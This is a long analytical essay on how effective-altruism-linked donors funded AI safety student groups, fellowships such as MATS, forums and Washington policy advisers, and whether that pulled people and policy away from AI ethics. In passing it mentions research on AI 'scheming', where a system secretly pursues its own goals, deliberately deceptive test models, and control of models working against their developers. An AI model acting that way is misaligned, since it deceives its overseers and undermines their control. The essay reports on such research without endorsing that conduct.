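Open Philanthropy's other correction, that student activities had taken under 5% of the reported half-billion, is fair, but that figure understates what the donors spent on bringing people into the field. When a student leaves a reading group for a paid fellowship and then joins a grant-funded nonprofit, the donors pay at every step, and most of that money falls outside the 5%.

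The spending has since grown a lot. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal reports that her team at Coefficient Giving gave over $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of talented people working on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. The grantees include student groups, careers advisers, training programmes, conferences and a shared office in Berkeley. This category is broader than student activities, but the 2025 total is at least six times what Open Philanthropy said it had spent on those activities over eight years.

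### The handover to Kairos

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it was closing its programme for university groups and that Kairos, a field-building nonprofit about a year old, would take over funding most of the AI safety groups. The foundation said that it still thought student groups were doing extremely impactful work, but that their organisers needed more active support than it had given them.

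*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the replacement, which adds mentoring to the funding and was to give groups about as much money as before. The fellowship is only for groups that focus on AI safety or policy, and Kairos refers effective altruism clubs to the Centre for Effective Altruism. A club on AI and civil rights might qualify under "policy", though the announcement doesn't discuss such a case.

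Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and has since raised $50 million. It is expanding its work with student groups because it now expects its most promising participants to be useful within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to estimate. There is room to expand, since the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* counts AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities.

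### Training places and the size of the field

After a reading group, the usual next step is a research fellowship. The best-known one, MATS, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, and its name used to include the Stanford initiative's initials. Kidd, who helps run it, calls it well funded by Coefficient Giving. MATS now offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, free housing and food, and $24,000 of computing power.

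MATS has become very hard to get into. In summer 2022 it accepted a third of its applicants. In summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants, or about one in 18, and 108 accepted, according to its *Stream–applicant matching*. Transformer reported that applications rose roughly twentyfold over three years. The donors paid for the places, but most of the extra demand probably came from progress in AI, since applications grew in the years after ChatGPT's release.

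MATS provides only a small part of the training now available. Kairos's part-time research programme had 309 trainees in autumn 2025 alone. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that various programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the best available headcount of the field, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. These figures come from listing every organisation the author could find, with help from an AI search tool, and estimating the staff of each from its website.

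Critics in the comments pointed out that this measures employment at AI safety organisations and misses academics who do the same work without the label. The list also counts 15 staff each at the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford co-founded, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, although both work largely on present harms. It counts 25 at a Cambridge centre, where a researcher said that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. It counts Apart Research twice. None of this would change the total much, but it means some of the "growth of AI safety" consists of AI ethics.

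A figure from BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, is harder to reconcile with the headcount. According to 80,000 Hours, close to 1,000 of the 7,000 or more people the courses have reached now work on AI safety full-time. Unless almost everyone in the field has taken a BlueDot course, either the field is now much bigger than 1,100 or BlueDot uses a looser definition of an AI safety job, and probably both are true.

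Two thousand trainees a year is a lot for a field of this size. Many will have to work on something else, and some may end up in AI ethics.

### How many people AI ethics could have lost

Suppose 100 people go through a training programme and then work on AI safety. If 5% of them would otherwise have gone into AI ethics, AI ethics has lost 5 people, which would be hard to notice. If 30% would have, it has lost 30, which is the estimated combined staff of AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute and would be a serious loss to a small field. Both percentages are invented.

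However, these figures assume that the programme changed all 100 careers. The organisers of a 2022 online course on AI alignment tried to find out how many careers their course had changed. They had admitted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. Two years later 123 did, so 105 people had entered the field. But when they applied, 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had shown no interest, and the organisers believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

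That suggests a programme may change about one career in five and merely speed up the rest. This is a rough guide, because it comes from one course, and some of the 85 might have given up without it. Their interest may also have come from some earlier project with the same donors. If one in five is right, the losses per 100 recruits look like this:

| Share who would otherwise have chosen AI ethics | Loss if the programme changed all 100 careers | Loss if it changed 20 |
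|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 people | 1 person |
| 30% | 30 people | 6 people |

The field added about 700 full-time workers between 2022 and 2025. Applying the lowest and highest figures in the table to all of them gives estimates of 7 and 210 people lost from AI ethics. Nobody can settle by argument which estimate is right.

Even these numbers could overstate the loss. AI ethics has a limited number of jobs and doctoral places, and when a good student turns one down, somebody else usually takes it. The field then loses only the difference between what the two would have contributed. If AI ethics were short of good applicants rather than jobs, it would lose everything the student would have contributed.

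### What recruits say about their choices

In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked each of them to list the four most important influences on their career. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named an effective altruism conference. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

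This is good evidence that the funded programmes mattered to people's careers. The survey left out people who went to a reading group and then did something else, but that matters less here, because only those who joined can have been diverted. The larger problem is that an influence can be important without being decisive. One of Bergal's colleagues said that a career grant and a fellowship had been very important to them, but that they would probably have gone into AI governance anyway. The question was about influences, so the answers don't show what anyone would have done instead.

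Bergal also collected the career stories of eight people whose work she admires. One had worried about human-level AI since high school. Another got a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and studied machine learning in order to work on AI safety. Ryan Kidd of MATS was doing a physics PhD, and moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI. A fourth had acted in film and television, and now makes videos about AI risk. In the summaries Bergal published, none of the eight considered AI ethics. A grantmaker arguing for more recruitment is unlikely to have picked a random sample, but it is hard to see why she would leave out people who had once cared about algorithmic bias, since their stories would have helped her case.

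The former MATS fellows are similar. Seventy-two of them, a little under half of those from the first four programmes, answered a career survey in 2024. When MATS asked whether the programme had done them any harm, some described what they had given up. One said they would have become a better engineer by staying in a machine-learning job. Another had annoyed a PhD supervisor by leaving temporarily to do something unrelated. A third said they would probably not have gone into technical research at all. Nobody mentioned AI ethics in the published answers, though MATS didn't ask about it.

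Fellows in summer 2023 got $4,800 a month, and 30% of respondents to the same survey said they would have come without a stipend. The stipend therefore cannot have drawn those respondents away from another field, though someone still had to pay for their mentors and housing.

Surveys of where alumni end up give limited evidence of whether programmes drew people away from AI ethics. MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That is a high retention rate, but it doesn't show whether those people came from AI ethics or from an unrelated field such as investment banking. MATS also treats a 2025 survey of 123 alumni as an upper bound on its impact, because successful people are more likely to reply.

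MATS also selects applicants for their views. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that for summer 2026 the programme scored how closely each applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference order. It isn't clear how much the score counted towards selection. But most people who apply to such a programme have presumably already made up their minds, so if people are diverted from AI ethics, it more likely happens earlier, in a reading group or an introductory course.

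Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics in language processing into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Transformer quotes their explanation that students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. This is the best evidence here that money and student demand can move researchers from one subject to another. But these researchers moved within computer science, and language processing is not AI ethics, although some people in it study bias.

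### Where else they might have gone

Industry is the most obvious alternative for the technical recruits. Someone who can get into MATS can usually get a machine learning job that pays much more than research. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. AI ethics also has to compete with those salaries, and would have to even if effective altruism had never existed.

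Students who went into AI safety might otherwise have worked on effective altruism's other causes, and there is some direct evidence of this diversion. Mukobi came from animal welfare and Kidd from climate change. Mukobi wrote that before his group split off, some members of Stanford's effective altruism club felt at times that it was only about AI. There may be a stronger case that AI safety drew students away from animal charities than from AI ethics.

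There is no comparable evidence for AI ethics. No published survey seems to have covered whether people in AI safety once planned to work on bias, surveillance or accountability, and there are no public accounts from students who seriously weighed the two fields and chose based on money. Critics could easily collect such accounts if they were common, so their absence is some evidence that they are rare, but it is weak evidence because hardly anyone has looked.

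It would not be very hard to test whether funded AI safety groups draw students away from AI ethics. Kairos could ask every new member of a student group what they expect to work on, and ask again three years later. Researchers could also compare universities that got a funded group early with similar ones that still have none, and see whether fewer students at the universities with groups went on to write about fairness or take jobs in AI ethics.

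Based on what is known, the true share is probably closer to 5% than to 30% for technical recruits, most of whom seem to have come from engineering, the sciences or effective altruism. It could easily be higher for policy recruits. Mukobi planned to recruit policy and social science students too, and nearly half the people in the 2025 headcount do non-technical work. A law student who wants to regulate AI could spend a career on discriminatory hiring software or on the risks from frontier models, with much the same training. If only one of those fields offered a funded fellowship, the student might well choose it for that reason.

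## Separate forums, fellowships and places to publish

In most sciences, researchers get their training, salary, critics and reputation from universities and academic journals. In AI safety, a person can instead learn the subject in a fellowship, live on a grant, publish on a web forum, and become known through other users' votes. EA-linked donors have paid for much of this. Their funding could have widened the gap with AI ethics in this way as well as through recruitment, because people who never face the same reviewers have little reason to read each other's work.

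### How people gain standing outside universities

Ahmed and colleagues looked for the AI safety community's shared habits in four kinds of activity. Ahmed came to the subject from the critics' side, since she had previously worked at the AI Now Institute, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where she met her co-authors.

| Activity | Who has paid | What it produces | How people gain standing |
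|---|---|---|---|
| Web forums and career advice | Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn's fund and smaller donors | Posts, comments, job listings, personal advice | Votes from readers, and promotion by moderators |
| Forecasting | Open Philanthropy, which had a grant programme for it, and other donors | Dates and probabilities for events in AI | A public record of good predictions |
| Research papers | AI companies, donor-funded non-profits, universities | Conference papers, preprints, forum posts | Sometimes peer review, otherwise the interest of known researchers |
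| Prize competitions | Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, research non-profits | Essays and technical proposals | Money and the judges' approval |

Forecasting is the most unusual of these. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* congratulates Peter Wildeford, who came first of 2,975 people in a yearly prediction contest. Wildeford helps lead two organisations linked to effective altruism, one of which works on AI policy. The blog's author says he often relies on Wildeford's writing about geopolitics, and that the contest result suggests his readers should too.

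A yearly forecasting contest is in some ways a fairer test of expertise than a professorship, because anyone can enter and the scoring is public. But its questions have to be settled within about a year. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether AI will cause human extinction, and skill at predicting elections is only modest evidence that someone can.

Prizes are also open to people without degrees or contacts. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI. It planned to have a panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent prediction records, help judge the entries. FTX then went bankrupt, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the competition, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay. He suggested that entrants save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

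That contest drew 135 entries in 2023 (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Its stated goal was to find considerations that could change the foundation's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Six winners shared $225,000 (EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Paying people to disagree suggests some openness, but Open Philanthropy's own staff judged the entries, and the organisers expected most of them to come from people who shared the staff's basic outlook.

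Other prizes were for technical work. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, received 197 proposals on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, and awarded $274,000 in prizes, according to the EA Crux Project, a reference site.

### The Alignment Forum

Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical research. It opened in October 2018, replacing a smaller forum from about 2015 (EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*). All of its posts also appear on LessWrong, where they make up a minority of the content.

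Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post without review. It had between 50 and 100 members in 2021, when the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* set out the admission rule. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to earn membership, "even if you are doing really great work". Researchers will probably get an offer only after several members are excited by their work, and the best way to achieve that is to post a lot of good material on LessWrong. The administrators set a high bar partly because each member can promote other people's posts to the forum, much as an editor would.

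*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint by a doctoral student in interpretability who had spent months on a review of 70 papers with Owen Shen, already a member of the forum. The student applied for membership three times and never got a reply. Shen finally reached a moderator through a personal contact and learned that the usual route to membership was to post on LessWrong and wait. When the review came out in 2021, Shen had to post it and answer the comments.

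A moderator apologised and said that the application form was a way to submit information, which the team looked at when it next sent out invitations. He defended the policy, saying that almost every researcher the team consulted before launching the forum had told them they wouldn't take part in an open one because the quality would be too low. He also argued that academic discussion usually happens in private, whereas the public could read this forum and reply on LessWrong.

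The student answered that a stranger can get into an academic conference by writing a good enough paper, and that getting one of their own safety papers into an AI conference had been easier than getting their review onto the forum. Both have a point. The forum was more public than a laboratory meeting, but an academic who knew no one in the community had no obvious way in, and might well have objected to starting on a site about rationality.

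In August 2021, the AI Alignment Forum's administrators made it easier for non-members to submit posts. Submissions now go into a queue, and the administrators promise a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for any rejection. That is much faster than any conference, though academic reviewers usually give longer explanations.

### Fellowships and non-profit laboratories

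MATS, a fellowship that now rejects most applicants, works like a short doctoral programme. It pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers who supervise a project, and fellows leave with a reference and perhaps a paper. Open Philanthropy gave about $1 million towards the second cohort in 2022, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* lists a further $3.4 million in June 2024 for two later rounds.

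MATS also lists Jake Mendel, a programme officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, among its mentors. A fellow could therefore have a supervisor whose employer funds the fellowship and many of the jobs the fellow will apply for next. Even if Mendel is an excellent supervisor, that fellow has a reason not to tell him that his employer's priorities are wrong.

ARENA is a shorter course, about five weeks long, that teaches the programming and machine-learning skills needed for technical safety research. Some people take it before they apply to MATS. EA-linked donors pay for much of this training too, according to Transformer, which has published one of the most detailed accounts of the field's insularity. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which makes Transformer's criticisms of the field more credible and its excuses for the field somewhat less so.

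After training, some researchers join non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests what the most advanced models can do. These groups are closely connected. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, its founder came from an AI company, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Transformer also reports that the Alignment Research Center's founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

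The non-profits do work that companies have little reason to do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted each paper into one of eleven categories:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
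| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Deliberately building small deceptive models to study | 1 |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be working against its developer | 0 |

The other four subjects had two or three papers each. Training on human feedback also makes chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass their makers, which helps explain why it came first. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may have done work they did not publish. Still, Redwood presented a paper on controlling untrusted models at a leading machine-learning conference in July 2024, when the three companies had published nothing on the subject. Without donors, that research might have started years later.

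This is a good argument for funding groups outside the companies, but a weaker one for funding them outside universities. It also doesn't explain why so few of these groups worked with people in AI ethics, who shared the goal of keeping researchers independent of the companies.

### Conferences in AI ethics

The main venue for AI ethics, FAccT, works like an ordinary academic conference. Researchers submit papers, anonymous reviewers reject most of them, and the Association for Computing Machinery publishes the rest. FAccT accepts work from lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. A FAccT paper counts towards a university job, while a popular forum post usually doesn't.

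Google sponsored FAccT until March 2021, when the organisers suspended the sponsorship after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had left the company. A conference on the harms of AI that takes money from an AI company has at least as clear a conflict of interest as a safety fellowship that takes money from Coefficient Giving.

AIES, which began in the same month as FAccT, fits less easily into a story of two separate camps. *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors. Two of them, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, exist largely to reduce existential risk. The others were IBM, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University and DeepMind's ethics group.

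The programme was as mixed as the list of sponsors. The call for papers listed "value alignment" next to "data bias" as concerns (ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*). The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The first session the next day was on value alignment, and the second, in the same room with the same chair, was on bias and fairness. That afternoon Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke about civil rights. The committee that chose the papers included Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna, who both work on AI safety, and the ethicists Shannon Vallor and Virginia Dignum. More than 300 people registered, and the event sold out, according to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

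Existential-risk money had also directly funded some work on ethics. Paula Boddington, an Oxford philosopher on the opening panel, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute to study codes of ethics for AI (AIES).

So donors worried about extinction helped pay for a meeting where people discussed biased classifiers, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had wanted to keep the fields apart. But this was only one meeting, and nobody seems to have published how much each sponsor gave. Neither sponsor was Open Philanthropy, whose choices mattered far more. Many fairness researchers also had their own conference in New York later that month. Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, a resource list from around that time, covers both fields on one page, with Open Philanthropy and MIRI under "AI Safety" and the FAT* conferences under "Fairness, Bias, Transparency".

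### Why safety researchers did not stay in universities

Parallel institutions formed for several reasons unrelated to what donors wanted. The most convincing for the early years is that academics didn't take AI safety seriously. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them thought alignment was "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

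This attitude could keep people from getting jobs. The student who complained about the Alignment Forum in 2021 wrote that candidates for professorships still kept quiet about long-term AI safety in their job talks, because mentioning it would lose them the offer, except perhaps at Berkeley. This is one student's impression, but the student had no reason to flatter the forum. If the impression was roughly right, a young researcher who wanted to work openly on the subject would have needed another employer, regardless of what the donors thought of universities.

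Money didn't always help inside a university either. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had plenty of outside funding, but the institute said the philosophy faculty stopped it from raising more money or hiring from 2020 on. The university closed the institute in 2024.

The second reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. If you expect human-level AI within two years, waiting for reviewers seems a poor use of time. But speed only explains why people publish before review. Other machine learning researchers also post preprints first, without leaving the universities, and AI ethics researchers use the same slow conferences.

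Third, Transformer says that American federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, which left it to private donors. But *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 analysis of the field's money and publications, found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national institutes and programmes. It calls the field before then "a one-donor field". Coefficient Giving's recent growth may have put philanthropy back ahead.

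The strongest models belong to companies. By 2025, training one took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can afford. This would have drawn researchers out of universities even if effective altruism had never existed, but it doesn't fully explain why they left. Delaney and colleagues point out that much interpretability research doesn't need the largest models, and some company employees say they get little more access than academics do.

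Companies also became less pleasant places to do this work from about 2022, when they began restricting what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers who disliked this, and who thought universities too slow or underfunded, had an obvious reason to join a non-profit.

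### Why they did not publish in the usual places

None of this stops non-profit researchers from sending papers to academic conferences. Krueger asked several of them why they didn't, and turned their answers into a short imagined conversation, *Publish or perish* (2023). They said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

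Krueger was describing only people outside both universities and the large AI companies, and he stylised what they said. Still, none of the reasons is about hostile reviewers. Academic prejudice may explain why these researchers worked elsewhere, but by their own account it wasn't why they had stopped submitting papers.

Here the donors do seem to have made a difference. A university lecturer who didn't want to write papers would soon lose their job, but these researchers could keep getting grants. Krueger concluded that they had an incentive problem, and that their funding should depend on producing work that outsiders could read and judge. Donors could have this effect without wanting a separate field, if they cared more about progress on the problem than about publication, which is a reasonable preference for a donor who thinks time is short.

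Krueger also offered a theory he called cynical, that not publishing protects researchers from competition because newcomers have to talk to them. Several commenters disagreed. One said that the posts were free to read and that journals are much better at keeping people out. Another thought researchers were likelier to be avoiding tedious formatting. That seems right to me, given human nature, but Krueger's point holds even if nobody intended the effect.

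The commenters also defended the forums on their merits. A former neuroscientist wrote that peer review is private and takes months, while forum comments appear in public at once. Another compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, arguing that climate modellers should spend most of their time talking to one another in their own jargon.

### Groupthink and rediscovery

The comparison with climate modellers works only if the specialists know their own literature, and critics say that many safety researchers don't. Academics in language processing told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignored the usual academic venues and so kept "rediscovering" existing methods. A reader of *Publish or perish* made the same complaint about forum posts that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as if the idea were new.

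The ignorance was mutual. Another reader had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some assumed that an author they had never heard of was unknown for a reason, and others couldn't tell what the article meant. In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia*, an interview from his time at Cambridge, Krueger said that machine-learning researchers and the existential-safety community each failed to appreciate the other's perspective.

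These examples all come from computer science and neighbouring fields. If forum researchers missed work by engineers who used the same methods on the same models, they were even less likely to come across a sociologist's paper on who gets to appeal against an algorithm. So the forums probably widened the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, though mostly through neglect.

Groupthink is harder to demonstrate. A 2025 paper compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts some 50 years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' signs. The paper noted that a small, overlapping set of people had written most of the scheming papers and already expected very powerful AI soon. It still treated the risk as serious and called for better experiments.

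In a more specific criticism quoted by Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The available numbers don't support the claim about grantmakers very well. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. But the grant figure may well leave out general grants to programmes such as MATS, and it doesn't measure Anthropic's influence on the many young researchers who hope to work there.

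Defenders of the forums can fairly reply that peer review in computer science works badly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have chatbots write their reviews that one major conference has publicly condemned the practice. Some critics of the AI industry also distrust the mainstream venues. The editors of the special issue that published Ahmed's study argued that a small group of industrialists limits what people can say in computer science publications (Hendrix). They too published outside computer science, in the internet studies journal *First Monday*.

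### How closed the system still is

AI safety is much less isolated than it was in 2021. Mainstream conferences now publish many safety papers, as Roytburg and Miller's count showed, though a lot of them have no connection to the donors' camp. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have plenty of students for it. Krueger had seven doctoral students at Cambridge before he moved to Montreal. A later review of *Publish or perish* said the community had moved significantly towards academic publishing in the two years after the post.

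All this has brought safety researchers closer to computer scientists, but not necessarily to AI ethics researchers, since a safety paper at a machine-learning conference may never reach anyone who goes to FAccT.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a more direct attempt to join the two fields. Stuart Russell chaired the committee that set it up in 2024, after the British government's AI Safety Summit (CDAC Network). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who warns about losing control of AI, gave a keynote at its first conference, in Paris in February 2025 (Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*). The second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters a year later, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

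People from the ethics side do attend. One panel in 2026 included an index of AI and human rights, a talk by Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and a speaker from the human rights group WITNESS (Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*). Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate of the association. Attending doesn't mean that these people talk to the safety researchers there or write anything with them afterwards, and the association is too young for co-authorship data to show whether they do.

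Existential-risk money also funds this venture. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million for general support, and the institute published another of $1.95 million in July 2026. It had helped sponsor the first AIES eight years earlier, and has always had a broader agenda than Open Philanthropy. The two grants total $3.8 million, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026 alone. A donor can evidently worry about extinction and still pay for the two fields to meet, but the largest such donor has put most of its money elsewhere.

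## Paying for policy advice and shaping how AI risk is framed

EA-linked donors have paid for policy advice as well as research, and critics say this drew governments away from the harms that AI ethics studies. They argue that grants pay for advisers, who persuade officials that catastrophe is the main danger from AI, and that the officials then write rules about catastrophe and neglect discriminatory hiring software. There is good evidence that grants paid for advisers, but the evidence for the later steps is weaker.

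### The grants and the fellows

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

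Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for two congressional committees important to AI rules.

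Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks directly:

| Recipient | What it does | Grants Bordelon reported |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Places fellows in government and think tanks | Nearly $3 million in 2022, for the first fellows |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Studies technology and national security | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 |
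| RAND | Advises the US government on defence and many other subjects | $5.5 million in April 2023 for AI risk, $10 million in May for biosecurity |

CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, while RAND had many other clients. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon a tenth of what it had given OpenAI in 2017, and the money paid for people who worked alongside the senators drafting AI bills. At least two of them attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023.

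### Objections and replies

Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the audit of face-analysis software that AIES published in 2019, also attended one of these forums. She told Bordelon that the focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing, which she thought would entrench the few companies able to comply. Civil rights groups had begun holding their own briefings in Congress, but Raji thought the other side had far more money and was much better coordinated.

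Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, explained how one worry could push out another. Congress, he said, looks at a technology for a while and then moves on, so there may be only one chance to pass a law. If that law is about catastrophe, biased software will go unaddressed. This is a claim about legislators, so experiments on the public's attention can't settle it. He also objected that the money was hard to see and that lawmakers might not know about their advisers' conflicts of interest.

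Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, replied that it did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine said the foundation had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and that many of its policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, said strict rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, and that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. CSET's spokeswoman said some of its researchers emphasised present harms.

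Even if all of this is true, a donor has no need to direct fellows who already share its views. Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and said it expected no particular worldview. A lawyer worried about predictive policing could have applied, but might reasonably have concluded that the programme was meant for people with other interests.

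Critics also suspected a financial motive. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to its president. Levine called the suspicion misguided and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like Anthropic and OpenAI most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). These ties matter for judging conflicts of interest, but much less for the dispute between the two fields, because advice that pushes bias off the agenda does the same damage whether the adviser is motivated by greed or sincere fear.

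Supporters and critics agreed that Horizon had been able to grow so fast because Congress had few staff who understood the technology. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science had already noticed this gap and also paid for congressional fellows. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Open Philanthropy was using a familiar method, which funders of AI ethics were also free to use.

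### A test for capture

Paying for advice is ordinary politics, and persuading senators is part of an adviser's job. The charge that donors "captured" the framing of AI risk should mean more than that. It should probably mean both that the donors' priorities pushed others out of the policies governments adopted and that those priorities would not have prevailed without the donors' money.

Displacement is fairly easy to check, because governments publish what they adopt. One can count pages or sessions, see who must comply, and look for subjects that officials dropped. Dependence is harder to check, but it helps to ask what else was pushing officials in the same direction, and whether they kept the same priorities after people close to the donors left office.

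Donors have captured the policy agenda only if AI ethics has lost ground and their money caused the loss. If donors persuade a government to add rules on biological weapons and it keeps its rules on bias, they have lengthened the agenda without taking anything from AI ethics. Nor are they to blame if the government drops the rules on bias for its own reasons. The Washington Examiner, which is critical of these donors, notes that donors often back people who already agree with them. A fellow who would have gone to Washington anyway, with the same opinions, is not evidence of the donor's influence.

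### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main US policy on AI at the time, 17 days after Bordelon's article appeared. RAND had helped to write it, and Politico later reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, especially for Section 4, on safety and security. Senator Ted Cruz cited that report in a letter demanding details of RAND's role (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate panel the month before it was signed.

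RAND said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Hiday said that sharing analysis with policymakers is RAND's purpose, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). But some of his colleagues feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruists' ideas, Bordelon told a Politico newsletter, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023).

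*Executive Order 14110* (2023) is the best place to look for capture, because the route from grant to adviser to rule is nearly complete. But its page count doesn't show capture. The order takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register. Section 4 fills about eight of them, and the sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy together fill about the same number. Some of Section 4 also deals with present harms, such as AI-generated sexual images of children or of real people who never consented.

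Page counts are a crude measure, and the critics' better argument is about what the order required. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to make AI companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological. The reports had to cover training plans, protection against theft, and the results of safety tests. The sections on present harms mostly told agencies to write reports and guidance. The order only "encouraged" regulators of housing and consumer finance to consider making lenders check their underwriting models for bias, and it placed no new duty on the lenders themselves.

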